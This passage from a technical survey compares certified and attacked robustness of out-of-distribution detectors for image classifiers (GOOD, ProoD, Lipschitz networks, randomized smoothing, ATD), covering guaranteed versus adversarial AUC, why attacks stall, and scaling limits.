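−y·f(x) + w · max(0, m − y·f(x)).

The first term pushes the scores of the two groups apart. The Lipschitz constraint stops this term from falling without limit, as it could in an ordinary network. The second term, with weight w, penalises scores on the wrong side of zero or within a margin m of it. Béthune and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the best 1-Lipschitz function for this loss is the signed distance plus m.

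The method generates its own outliers, so unlike GOOD and ProoD, it needs no collection of outlier images. It starts from random points in the input space and follows the gradient of f to move each one part of the way towards the current boundary. The network then trains on these points as outliers, and the two steps alternate. This concentrates the outliers near the data, where the boundary is hardest to learn.

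### Certified AUCs from one-class training

Béthune and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using only images of that class. The outliers are the test images of the other nine classes. Their certified AUC allows an attacker to lower in-distribution scores by ε as well as raise outlier scores by ε:

certified AUC = P[ f(x) > f(z) + 2ε ].

The printed formula shifts the scores in the wrong direction, which would make the AUC rise with ε. The reported values fall, so the formula is probably a misprint.

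If only the outliers can move, as in the worst-case AUC used for GOOD and ProoD, the shift is ε instead of 2ε. Each value for attacks on both inliers and outliers therefore also holds for attacks on outliers alone with twice the radius. The table gives the average over ten classes, in percent.

| Radius, both groups attacked | Radius, only outliers attacked | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.5 | 57.4 |
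| 8/255 | 0.06 | 93.2 | 53.1 |
| 16/255 | 0.13 | 89.9 | 48.8 |
| 36/255 | 0.28 | 78.4 | 38.4 |
| 72/255 | 0.56 | 57.5 | 22.5 |

The MNIST results are averages over digits, and they vary widely from digit to digit. At the largest radius, the detectors for 0 and 1 still have a certified AUC of 96.2%, but the one for 2 has only 14.1%.

On CIFAR-10, the detector itself is weak, with a clean AUC of 57.4%, only slightly better than random scoring. Deep SVDD, an earlier neural one-class method without certificates, reaches 64.8%. When Béthune and colleagues trained on photographs of cats and used dogs as outliers, the AUC barely exceeded 55%. They attribute these failures to the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of how much the content of two pictures differs. Two photographs of cats against different backgrounds can be further apart than photographs of a cat and a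 dog on the same sofa.

The certified AUC also falls steeply as the radius grows. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.56 just contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01 used for GOOD on CIFAR-10, so the GAUC of 22.5% for the ℓ2 ball also applies to the ℓ∞ ball. However, one-class detection is a different and harder task than the one GOOD was trained for.

Béthune and colleagues also attacked their detectors with a gradient method from three random starting points. They report much better robustness than Deep SVDD, especially on CIFAR-10, but they plot the results without giving numbers for the gap between attacks and certificates. In theory the gap should be small, because if the score changes at the maximum rate everywhere, an attacker who follows the gradient can raise it by the full ε, which makes the certificate exact. Real networks don't reach that rate everywhere, partly because orthogonality is harder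 to enforce in convolutional layers.

The certificate does not depend on the signed distance, and a 1-Lipschitz network trained on real outlier images might separate photographs better. Such a network could, for example, replace ProoD's discriminator. Meinke and colleagues note that their architecture could handle other kinds of perturbation with bounds from a different method.

### Four ways to bound a score

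The table compares the methods as these papers apply them to outliers. Costs are per image.

| Method | Norm | Guarantee | Training required | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | ℓ∞ | Certain, for one radius at a time | On the bounds themselves | About two network passes |
| Randomized smoothing | ℓ2 | Holds with a chosen probability, for the smoothed score only | None in principle, but noise training or a denoiser helps | Often thousands of passes, and many in deployment too |
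| Stronger verifiers | ℓ∞ | Certain, for one radius at a time | None | Seconds to hours |
| Lipschitz networks | ℓ2 | Certain, for all radii at once | A constrained architecture trained from the start | One pass |

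## The gap between certified and attacked detection rates

The worst-case AUC of a detector lies somewhere between its guaranteed AUC (GAUC) and its adversarial AUC (AAUC). For some certified detectors these two values are less than a point apart, and for others they differ by 30 points or more. Loose bounds push the GAUC below the worst-case AUC, and weak attacks leave the AAUC above it, so the gap has two parts:

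AAUC − GAUC = (AAUC − worst-case AUC) + (worst-case AUC − GAUC)

Nobody can compute the worst-case AUC of these networks, so neither part of the gap can be measured directly. But a stronger attack on the same network cannot lower the AAUC below the worst-case AUC, so any points it removes from the gap were due to the earlier attack's weakness. Likewise, any points that a tighter verifier removes were due to loose bounds. For example, Berrada and colleagues' verifier raised the GAUC of a house-number classifier from 65% to 86% at radius 0.01, while the AAUC was 95%. At least 21 of the original 30 points therefore came from loose bounds. The other nine could come from loose bounds, a weak attack, or both.

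### One network under two attacks

The same is true of attacks on the published GOOD networks for CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked these networks when introducing the method, and Meinke and colleagues also attacked them, at the same radius of 0.01, to compare them with ProoD. The table gives both results in percent.

| Network and outliers | GAUC, GOOD paper | AAUC, GOOD paper | GAUC, ProoD paper | AAUC, ProoD paper |
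|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₈₀, CIFAR-100 | 42.3 | 48.2 | 42.5 | 63.9 |
| GOOD₈₀, smooth noise | 59.4 | 74.1 | 57.3 | 88.5 |
| GOOD₁₀₀, CIFAR-100 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| GOOD₁₀₀, smooth noise | 66.8 | 67.9 | 66.6 | 67.5 |

The GAUCs barely differ, because both papers compute the same interval bounds and only the samples of outliers changed. The AAUCs of GOOD₈₀ differ by about 15 points. The lower value is more informative, since a successful attack proves that the detector fails on that image. In the ProoD paper, GOOD₈₀ has a gap of 21.4 points on CIFAR-100 images, and about 16 of them must come from the weakness of that paper's attack. The remaining six or so points come from loose bounds and any weakness in the earlier attack.

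The later evaluation, by Meinke and colleagues, was weaker even though it used more kinds of attack. Both papers ran Auto-PGD with the same settings. Meinke and colleagues added a second gradient attack and Square Attack, while Bitterwolf and colleagues added a transfer attack, which starts from the images that worked best against other networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues had about a dozen CIFAR-10 networks to draw on, including several GOOD networks trained with other values of Q. Meinke and colleagues describe no transfer attack, which probably explains why their evaluation was weaker, though neither paper tests this.

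Meinke and colleagues suggest that GOOD's gaps are larger than ProoD's because an attack on GOOD must maximise confidence in an essentially random class. The attack may climb towards whichever class leads at the start and miss one that could reach higher confidence. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GOOD₁₀₀ has the same ten classes and a gap of only half a point on CIFAR-100 images.

The same contrast appears in the versions that Meinke and colleagues retrained on OpenImages. On house numbers, GOOD₈₀ has a GAUC of 43.4% and an AAUC of 76.8%, while GOOD₁₀₀ has 34.9% and 36.3%. The 76.8% is probably too high, since the transfer attack lowered the AAUC of the published GOOD₈₀.

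### Why attacks on outliers stall

A gradient attack needs a nonzero gradient to follow. If all ReLUs in some layer have negative inputs, small changes to the image don't affect the output, and the gradient is exactly zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that this is unlikely around in-distribution images, because a network that classifies well must respond to them. Around outliers, however, training aims for constant low confidence. The resulting flat regions can be good for security, but they can also prevent a gradient attack from finding steep regions nearby.

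Random starting points can fail to get an attack out of a region where the detector's confidence is flat. Suppose the confidence stays at 10% until the average pixel value rises by 0.001, and then climbs steeply. An attacker with a radius of 0.01 can raise the average ten times as far as necessary by brightening every pixel. But if a starting point changes each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image independently and at random, the changes nearly cancel, and the average typically moves by only 0.0001. Reaching the slope by chance would take a deviation almost ten times the typical size, so in practice every restart begins in the flat region. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise the score, so it also has nothing to guide it while every image it tries has the same score.

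On MNIST, where the radius is 0.3, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a uniformly random start often moved the image into a region where a GOOD network's output was completely flat, so they started Auto-PGD within 0.01 of the original image. For a second attack, they raised the contrast as far as the ball allows, setting pixel values above 0.7 to 1 and lowering all others by up to 0.3, because such images were more likely to have usable gradients.

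That second attack also undoes any step that fails to raise the confidence and halves the step size. After a successful step, it multiplies the step size by 1.1. Without this precaution, one long step can leave the attack stuck in a flat region. Meinke and colleagues used the same procedure for ProoD, but their starting points included a lower-contrast version of the image. Which starting points work seems to depend on the network, and an evaluator cannot know in advance whether they have included enough starting points.

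Comparing outlier exposure (OE) with CEDA shows how misleading a single attack can be. The two methods differ only in the loss they apply to unaltered outliers and usually perform almost alike, but CEDA looked much more robust when transfer attacks were left out. Even with transfer attacks included, its AAUC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is 31.9%, compared with 11.0% for OE. Part of this difference may be an artefact, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that some of their AAUCs may be too high despite the effort they put into the attacks.

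An attack can also fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, re-examined OSAD, a defence that trains on attacked in-distribution images and adds denoising layers to the network. Its developers had tested it with attacks on the class label. Such an attack on in-distribution images lowers OSAD's AUC only from its clean value of 82.7% to 81.3%. An attack on the detection score lowers it to 54.4%.

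### Where the bounds are nearly exact

ProoD's GAUC and AAUC differ by at most 1.4 points on its main test sets, so a tighter verifier could raise the GAUC by no more than that. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and house numbers as the outliers, the AAUC is 44.2 points below the clean AUC and the GAUC is 45 points below it. A much higher GAUC would therefore require a network that better separates attacked outliers from in-distribution images.

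The small gap also shows that the attack is strong enough for this network, but an attack that works well on one detector may be too weak for another. Much the same set of attacks gave an AAUC about 15 points too high for the published GOOD₈₀.

ProoD's bounds are this tight for two reasons. Training on interval bounds makes them nearly exact for the small discriminator. The certificate also assumes that the classifier is completely certain, which is nearly true of an OE classifier under attack because it is so easy to fool. The gap widens when the classifier is harder to fool, and it grew to 61 points against CIFAR-100 when Meinke and colleagues combined the discriminator with a classifier trained to resist attacks. Without the discriminator, that classifier's AAUC is only 0.3 points lower, so almost all of the measured robustness comes from the classifier, whose robustness the certificate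 does not count.

Uniform noise, in which every pixel value is random, is an exception even for the ordinary ProoD detector. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, the GAUC is 35.0% and the AAUC is 94.7%. For the discriminator alone, both are 46.7%, so its bounds are as tight as usual. The gap must come from the classifier, which the attack could not make confident on noise.

Meinke and colleagues take the unusually large gap as a sign that a more powerful attack might succeed. The gap is equally consistent with the certificate being too pessimistic, since the classifier may really have low confidence everywhere around an image of pure noise. Even an ordinarily trained network has an AAUC of 83.1% on uniform noise, though its AAUC is below 1% on photographs from CIFAR-100. Deciding between the two explanations would require either a successful attack or a useful bound on an 18-layer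 classifier, and interval arithmetic cannot provide such a bound.

For photographs of textures, the gap is much smaller, with a GAUC of 57.6% and an AAUC of 63.1%. The discriminator's gap is again only 0.6 points, so most of the difference must come from the classifier.

### Comparisons with uncertified detectors

A detector whose AAUC exceeds another's GAUC is not necessarily more robust, but the comparison can be strong evidence that it is. On CIFAR-10, this comparison favours an uncertified detector.

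Chen and colleagues published ATOM and ACET networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Meinke and colleagues attacked these networks at a radius of 0.01, about a third as large. The table compares the AAUCs with the GAUC of ProoD's discriminator, which is the highest guaranteed value in each column. All values are percentages. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 outliers for the CIFAR-10 detectors and CIFAR-10 outliers for the CIFAR-100 detectors.

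| In-distribution | Detector and measure | Other CIFAR | House numbers | Classrooms | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM, AAUC | 14.4 | 8.6 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| | ACET, AAUC | 80.5 | 87.6 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| | Discriminator alone, GAUC | 61.0 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM, AAUC | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| | ACET, AAUC | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| | Discriminator alone, GAUC | 50.3 | 69.8 | 63.8 | 63.8 |

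On CIFAR-100, both uncertified detectors collapse under attack, and the discriminator is provably more robust than either. On CIFAR-10, ACET's score under attack is well above every certified value, and ACET is probably more robust than the discriminator. An ACET network trained by Bitterwolf and colleagues still had an AAUC of 74.5% on CIFAR-100 images after the transfer attack that was so effective against GOOD₈₀. It would have to lose about 13 more points to fall to the discriminator's level.

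ACET's success on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to other training runs. When Meinke and colleagues retrained it with OpenImages as outliers, its AAUC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 4.0%. They report that training ACET and ATOM gives inconsistent results and sometimes produces almost no robustness. Their retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-10 has an AAUC of 98.4% on resized images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, but only 12.1% on cropped ones. Their retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-100 did much better under attack, with an AAUC of 50.3% against CIFAR-10, but it classified only 68.3% of images correctly, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training.

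An attacked result is hard to transfer from one network to another, or even from one set of outliers to another. A certificate does not transfer either, but unlike an attacked result, it does not depend on the skill of the person who computes it.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that certified detectors cannot compete with adversarially trained ones at the common radius of 8/255. They report no measurements of GOOD or ProoD to support this, but their own detector, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), makes the claim plausible. In ATD, a network trained to resist attacks converts an image into features, and a small discriminator uses them to classify the image as in-distribution or not. The discriminator's training data include attacked in-distribution images, attacked photographs of food as outliers, and artificial features from a generator trained to fool it.

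With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, ATD has a clean AUC of 94.3%, averaged over eight outlier sets. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, its AUC is 86.2% when the attack changes only the outliers and 69.3% when it also changes the in-distribution inputs. For CIFAR-100, the corresponding values are 87.7%, 73.9% and 55.3%. At the same radius, ProoD's adversarial AUC (AAUC) for CIFAR-10 is at most 52.7% on each of its four main outlier sets. The test sets differ, but the gap between the two detectors is large. Loose bounds cannot explain it, because ProoD's AAUC is an upper limit on its robustness.

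ATD's own figure could still fall. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used 100 attack steps and a single random start, then repeated the test with AutoAttack, which lowered the AUC with attacked outliers only slightly, from 86.2% to 86.1%. They also found that the result stopped changing after about 50 steps, but an attack can also stop making progress in a flat region. Their transfer test used images from one-step attacks on other detectors and did not continue the search from there, so it was much weaker than the transfer attack on GOOD. However, ATD's lead over the uncertified detectors in their main comparison did not come from a weaker test, since most of those detectors faced only ten attack steps.

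Their result for ATOM is a reason for caution. On CIFAR-100, they report an AUC of 72.8% with outliers attacked at 8/255, whereas Meinke and colleagues reduced the published ATOM network's AUC to 15.0% or less at a third of that radius. The worst-case AUC cannot rise as the ball grows, so if both results are for the same network and images, the attack at 8/255 missed most of the weakness. Different outliers or a different training run may account for some of the discrepancy.

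Not every recent defence reaches ATD's reported level. Stoica and colleagues report 54.3% for ROSS at the same radius, which is closer to ProoD's results under attack than to ATD's, though the outliers again differ.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe most earlier detectors as worse than random under attack because their AUC falls below 50%. That description is too harsh, because random scoring would also fall below 50% under attack.

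### At a fixed threshold

The guarantees look much weaker at a fixed threshold, which an operator has to choose. The table gives the false positive rates, in percent, that Meinke and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 at the usual 95% setting. GOOD₈₀ and GOOD₁₀₀ are the retrained versions.

| Outliers | Detector | Clean FPR | Attacked (AFPR) | Guaranteed (GFPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | OE | 15.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
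| | GOOD₈₀ | 26.8 | 48.8 | 100.0 |
| | GOOD₁₀₀ | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| | Discriminator alone | 76.9 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| | ProoD | 9.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | GOOD₈₀ | 65.1 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| | Discriminator alone | 83.9 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| | ProoD | 48.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Classrooms | GOOD₈₀ | 6.0 | 24.7 | 100.0 |
| | Discriminator alone | 76.7 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| | ProoD | 0.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

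ProoD rejects 90.9% of unaltered house-number images but accepts all of them under attack. The certified upper bound of 100% on the acceptance rate is therefore tight. At this threshold, ProoD is practically as vulnerable as OE, even though its worst-case AUC is at least 53.3% and OE's is zero.

GOOD₈₀'s worst-case acceptance rate on house numbers is unknown. The attack gets 48.8% of them accepted, and the certificates do not rule out 100%. The same attacks were weak against the published GOOD₈₀, which suggests that the worst-case rate is above 48.8%. If the attacked rates are even roughly right, GOOD₈₀ is by far the most robust of these detectors on house numbers and classrooms, but this has not been proven.

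Only the discriminator has useful guarantees. It provably rejects 15.1% of house numbers, and its attacked and guaranteed rates are nearly equal. But it accepts 76.9% of unaltered house numbers. It does better on Restricted ImageNet, where its guaranteed rate is 63.7% for photographs of cars and 65.2% for flowers. ProoD's rate is 100% for both.

### How a fair GAUC can mean no guaranteed detection

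The GAUC gives partial credit for ceilings above the threshold and the GFPR gives none, so the two measures constrain each other only when the GAUC is very high. Let r be the share of outliers that the detector provably rejects, which is 1 minus the GFPR. Each of these outliers contributes at most 1 to the average that makes up the GAUC. Every other outlier has a ceiling at or above the threshold, so at most 95% of in-distribution images score above it. Therefore

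GAUC ≤ r + 0.95 · (1 − r), which gives r ≥ (GAUC − 0.95) / 0.05.

Any GAUC up to 95% is compatible with no guaranteed detection at all.

In ProoD, the bias shift Δ pushes the ceilings above the threshold. Take a dog near the bottom of the accepted 95%, to which the classifier gives a confidence of 0.60 and the discriminator a probability of 0.30 of being in-distribution. Take also an outlier for which the discriminator's certified maximum is 0.15. With ten classes, the mixture gives these values:

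| | Δ = 0 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the dog, which sets the threshold | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Ceiling of the outlier | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Without the shift, the ceiling is just below the threshold and the detector provably rejects the outlier. With the shift, the dog's score cannot rise above the classifier's 0.60, while the outlier's ceiling can approach 1 because the certificate assumes a completely certain classifier. For provable rejection, the outlier's certified maximum before the shift would have to be below about 0.05. The classifier is often least sure about the images that set the threshold, so this difference affects them most. The classifier is more confident on the average in-distribution image, so the difference is smaller there and the GAUC falls less.

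GOOD₈₀ seems to have the opposite problem, a threshold that is too low. On uniform noise, the published network has a mean ceiling of 12.3% and a GAUC of 95.3%. If the ceilings lie close to their mean, nearly 5% of CIFAR-10 images must have a confidence below about 12%, so the 95% threshold is also about 12%, barely above the minimum confidence of 10%. Unaltered house numbers have a mean confidence of 13.3% on this network, but their mean ceiling is 67.5%. Very few photographs are likely to have a ceiling below 12%. The retrained network may have a somewhat different threshold, but a similar tail of low-confidence images would explain its guaranteed rate of 100%.

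On an easier task, GOOD gives useful bounds on the attacked false positive rate, which Meinke and colleagues conclude is beyond all current methods. Their conclusion does hold for the complete classifiers in their experiments. With house numbers as the in-distribution, GOOD₁₀₀ has a GAUC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 at radius 0.03. By the inequality above, it provably rejects at least 46% of those outliers at the 95% threshold. For classrooms, where the GAUC is 98.9%, it rejects at least 78%. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not report false positive rates, so the actual guarantees may be better.

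ProoD's users could also recover some guaranteed detection by applying a second threshold to the discriminator alone and rejecting an image if either score is too low. With both thresholds at the usual setting, this rule would provably reject the same 15.1% of house numbers as the discriminator and would accept at most 9.1% of unaltered ones, but it might reject up to 10% of in-distribution images instead of 5%. Meinke and colleagues do not test such a rule.

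## Limits of scale in depth, classes, image size, radius and cost

Most of the guarantees described so far come from small networks, small images and small perturbations. GOOD's certified network for photographs has eight layers, and ProoD's has five. Images are typically 32 × 32 pixels, and the usual radius for CIFAR is 0.01. Some of these limits follow from how the bounds work, while others may only reflect what researchers have tried.

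### Depth and width

ProoD's discriminator for CIFAR has three convolutional layers, a pooling layer and two fully connected layers. Its roughly 3 million weights take up 11 MB. GOOD's network takes up 135 MB, more than a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network. Nearly all of that is in one layer, which connects 65,536 values to 512 neurons and so has about 34 million weights. In the discriminator, the pooling layer averages each 2 × 2 block of values into one, and the next layer has only 128 neurons and so 2.1 million weights.

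Average pooling also works well with interval arithmetic. If each of four values can move by at most r, their average can also move by at most r, so pooling shrinks the image without widening the intervals.

Meinke and colleagues tested whether larger discriminators give better guarantees by training ten networks of different widths, with five to eight layers, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and Tiny Images as outliers. The guaranteed AUC showed no relation to the number of weights. Most differences were small, and chance could explain some of them, because the standard discriminator's guaranteed AUC had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 images and 1.7 points on house numbers across five training runs.

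The experiment is good evidence against modest increases in size but provides little evidence about much deeper networks, since even the deepest of the ten networks has fewer than half as many layers as a ResNet18. Meinke and colleagues also shortened training from 1,000 epochs to 300, which may have held back the larger networks more than the smaller ones.

The standard discriminator separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images poorly even without an attack, with a clean AUC of only 67.4% on CIFAR-100 images after training with Tiny Images. This limits it more than loose bounds do, since its guaranteed and adversarial AUCs nearly coincide. A likely reason for the poor separation is that training for tight intervals discourages weights whose effects cancel, which prevents a larger network from making full use of its extra weights.

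SABR, which propagates only a small box inside the ball, relaxes this restriction for class labels. Applying it to ProoD would mean attacking each training outlier, placing a small box around the highest-scoring point found, and using the upper bound for that box in the discriminator's loss. The loss would no longer cover the whole ball, so interval bounds on the trained network would probably be loose, and a stronger verifier would have to compute the certificates. This is more practical for a discriminator than for a classifier, because the discriminator is a small network with a single output, so the verifier has only one problem to solve per outlier.

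### Number of classes

GOOD has to bound the difference between every pair of logits. Meinke and colleagues tried to train it on CIFAR-100 with the published code and CIFAR-10 settings, but accuracy stayed below 25%, compared with 77.4% for a normally trained ResNet18.

The extra computation is too small to explain this failure. With a hundred classes and 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, bounding all the differences takes about 10 million multiplications per image, while an ordinary pass through GOOD's network takes over 500 million. The extra computation would matter with a thousand classes, where bounding the differences would take about a billion multiplications, roughly as many as all the other bounds together.

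With the same bounds on the differences, the confidence ceiling falls as the number of classes grows, so its formula does not explain the difficulty with many classes either. If every difference has an upper bound of 5, the ceiling is 94% with ten classes and 60% with a hundred, because the other classes take up more of the probability.

The training loss is a more plausible cause. It depends only on the largest bound, so for each outlier a training step directly lowers just one of the 9,900 differences that arise with a hundred classes. The training schedule was also delicate, even with ten classes, and Meinke and colleagues did not adjust it. Their result shows that GOOD's recipe does not carry over to CIFAR-100, but a different schedule or loss might work.

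Meinke and colleagues write that ProoD scales easily to many classes because it needs only one bound regardless of their number. This is true of the computation, but detection becomes harder when the in-distribution data are more varied. Replacing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 lowers the discriminator's guaranteed AUC from 65.6% to 58.2% on house numbers and from 71.5% to 66.9% on classrooms.

Their experiments use at most a hundred classes. Restricted ImageNet has high-resolution images but only nine classes, and its training outliers came from the remaining ImageNet classes. A detector for all thousand classes would need outliers from another source, and its discriminator would have to distinguish a thousand kinds of object from everything else.

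### Image size

High resolution has so far been less of an obstacle for interval bounds than one might expect. ProoD's guaranteed AUC is between 57.5% and 67.4% for the three sets of photographs used with Restricted ImageNet, compared with 46.1% to 58.3% for the three non-synthetic sets used with CIFAR-10. The tasks differ, and telling animals from cars is probably easier than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, but the comparison shows that interval bounds can remain useful on images with 49 times as many pixels.

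The Restricted ImageNet discriminator has the same five layers as the CIFAR discriminator, with two more pooling layers. These pooling layers and one stride-2 convolution reduce a 224 × 224 image to a 14 × 14 grid before the first fully connected layer. An ℓ∞ ball also has the same radius in each pixel at any resolution, so the input intervals do not widen as the resolution increases.

Smoothing works with ℓ2 balls, where the number of pixel values d matters, because an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 0.01·√d to contain the ℓ∞ ball. Keeping the ceiling for an outlier with a smoothed score of 0.20 below 0.50 requires ε/σ to be less than 0.84, and therefore

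σ > 0.01·√d / 0.84.

| Image | Pixel values d | ℓ2 radius needed | Noise σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so both noise levels are severe. Even with its denoiser, DISTRO's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 already falls by 17 points when σ rises from 0.12 to 0.25. At σ = 0.12, the ℓ2 radius of 0.10 from the earlier examples corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0018 for a CIFAR image, or about half a brightness step.

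Large images are no harder to certify than small ones, even though they require more noise. Shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 32 × 32 by averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of 7, from 4.6 to 0.66, which is the level required for a CIFAR image. However, the extra resolution of large images does not help much, because the noise hides the fine detail.

The same reasoning applies to Lipschitz networks, whose scores can change by at most the ℓ2 distance between inputs. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.01 can change the score by up to 3.9 at 224 × 224, compared with 0.55 at 32 × 32. But the distance between two photographs that differ by 0.2 in every pixel value also grows, from 11 to 78. The perturbation is 5% of that distance at both resolutions, so a network whose scores for the two photographs differ by the full distance has the same relative margin.

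### Are the limits of smoothing permanent?

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, review several proofs that smoothing gets weaker as the number of dimensions grows. For some families of noise, the largest ℓp radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to

1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

For p = 2, the exponent is zero and the radius need not shrink. For ℓ∞, 1/p is zero, so the radius shrinks like 1/√d, which matches the conversion above.

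Ettedgui and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the certificates rather than in smoothing. A standard certificate uses only the classifier's average output over the noise, so it must hold for every classifier with that average. The actual classifier may be much more robust than the least robust of these.

They illustrate this with noise spread evenly over a ball around the image. Suppose the wrong class occupies only a very thin cone with its tip at the image. Shifting the ball then barely changes the share of correct labels, so the smoothed classifier is safe. But the certificate uses no information about the region outside the original ball, so it must count all of that region as the wrong class. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so even a small shift moves most of the volume into this unknown region. The certified probability of the right class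 falls towards 0 while the true probability stays at 1.

Real classifiers don't have such convenient boundaries, so Ettedgui and colleagues also tested three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with this kind of noise. They proved that the standard certificate is not the best possible at any image where the probability of the predicted class rises as the noise ball grows. When they enlarged the radius by 0.05, that probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The test shows that a better certificate exists but not how much better it is, so the practical gain could be small.

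Their remedy is to probe the classifier with several kinds of noise when computing the certificate. The deployed classifier still uses only the original noise, so its accuracy does not change. With enough noise distributions, the certificate can come as close as desired to the true worst case, but the number of distributions in their proof grows exponentially with the dimension. They show that prior knowledge about the shape of the decision boundary can greatly reduce this number, but such knowledge is hard to get for a deep network.

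Ettedgui and colleagues analyse classifiers with two labels and do not consider outlier detection. Their certificates would apply directly to a detector that labels each noisy copy "in" or "out" and returns the majority label. A detector that averages confidences would need a separate certificate for each confidence level, as in the method that uses the distribution of scores. The computation required for sampling would remain the main difficulty for both.

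### Larger perturbations

Meinke and colleagues also tested their networks at the more common radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, without retraining them. The table gives the guaranteed AUC in percent.

| In-distribution and outliers | Discriminator, 0.01 | Discriminator, 8/255 | ProoD, 0.01 | ProoD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 57.1 | 44.1 | 46.1 | 39.2 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 65.6 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
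| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | 41.1 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet, flowers | 76.8 | 60.4 | 57.5 | 42.8 |

When the radius triples, ProoD drops only about 7 points on CIFAR-10, while the discriminator alone drops about 13, possibly because the bias shift has already placed many of ProoD's ceilings above most in-distribution scores, leaving fewer correctly ranked pairs to lose. Retrained GOOD₈₀ shows a similar drop, from 47.1% to 37.5% on CIFAR-100 images.

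Meinke and colleagues describe ProoD's guarantees for CIFAR-100 as quite weak at a radius of 8/255. The guaranteed AUC was already only 17.3% at a radius of 0.01, so the larger radius is not the main problem.

The interval bounds also loosen somewhat outside the radius used in training. For the CIFAR-10 discriminator tested on house numbers, the gap between the guaranteed and adversarial AUC grows from 0.8 points at a radius of 0.01 to 4.6 points at 8/255. A tighter verifier could therefore raise the guaranteed AUC a little more at 8/255 than at 0.01.

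Guarantees do not always extend so well to larger balls. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained GOOD₁₀₀ on handwritten digits with a radius of 0.3. When they raised the radius to 0.4 for testing, the guaranteed AUC for pictures of clothing fell from 78.0% to 48.8%. This increase in radius is much smaller in relative terms than in the CIFAR experiments, but larger in absolute terms, at 0.1 per pixel instead of about 0.02.

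Training at a radius near 8/255 (about 0.031) is possible on an easy task, since GOOD trained its house-number classifier at 0.03 and got nearly perfect guarantees. On CIFAR-10, both GOOD and ProoD trained at 0.01. A larger training radius would probably strengthen the guarantees at 8/255 and weaken clean detection, but neither paper reports testing this.

### Training and running costs

Training ProoD's discriminator on a single consumer graphics card took around 16 hours for CIFAR and 44 hours for Restricted ImageNet, including an evaluation after every epoch. The shorter 100-epoch schedule for CIFAR would take less than two hours if the time is proportional to the number of epochs.

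Choosing the bias shift can take more compute than the certified training. A CIFAR classifier takes about 4 hours and 20 minutes to train, so training one for each of the seven candidate shifts takes about 30 hours. For Restricted ImageNet, each classifier took about 15 hours on four data-centre GPUs, or about 420 GPU-hours for all seven. Separate training avoids this because changing the shift then requires no retraining.

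Certified training still takes less compute than training on attacked outliers. Computing interval bounds takes about as much compute as two passes through the network, whereas the attack that Bitterwolf and colleagues used to train ACET takes 40 gradient steps per batch. Meinke and colleagues considered ATOM and ACET too computationally demanding to train at ImageNet resolution, so they did not compare ProoD with either method on Restricted ImageNet.

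Certificates from interval bounds also take much less compute than thorough attacks. Meinke and colleagues attacked each CIFAR outlier with up to 3,900 gradient steps and another 5,000 queries without gradients. Computing the certificate takes only the equivalent of two passes through the small discriminator.

Certification by smoothing requires a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 evaluation in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* covers 10,000 in-distribution images and eight sets of 1,000 outliers. With 10,000 noisy copies of each image, it takes about 180 million passes through the diffusion model and the classifier. The paper lists this computation as a drawback of the method, and its experiments use images no larger than CIFAR's.

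Using fewer copies saves computation but weakens the certificate, because the allowance for sampling error grows. The table shows the effect for an outlier whose sample average is 0.20, with σ = 0.12, an ℓ2 radius of 0.10 and a failure probability of 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Allowance for sampling error | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.186 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.52 |

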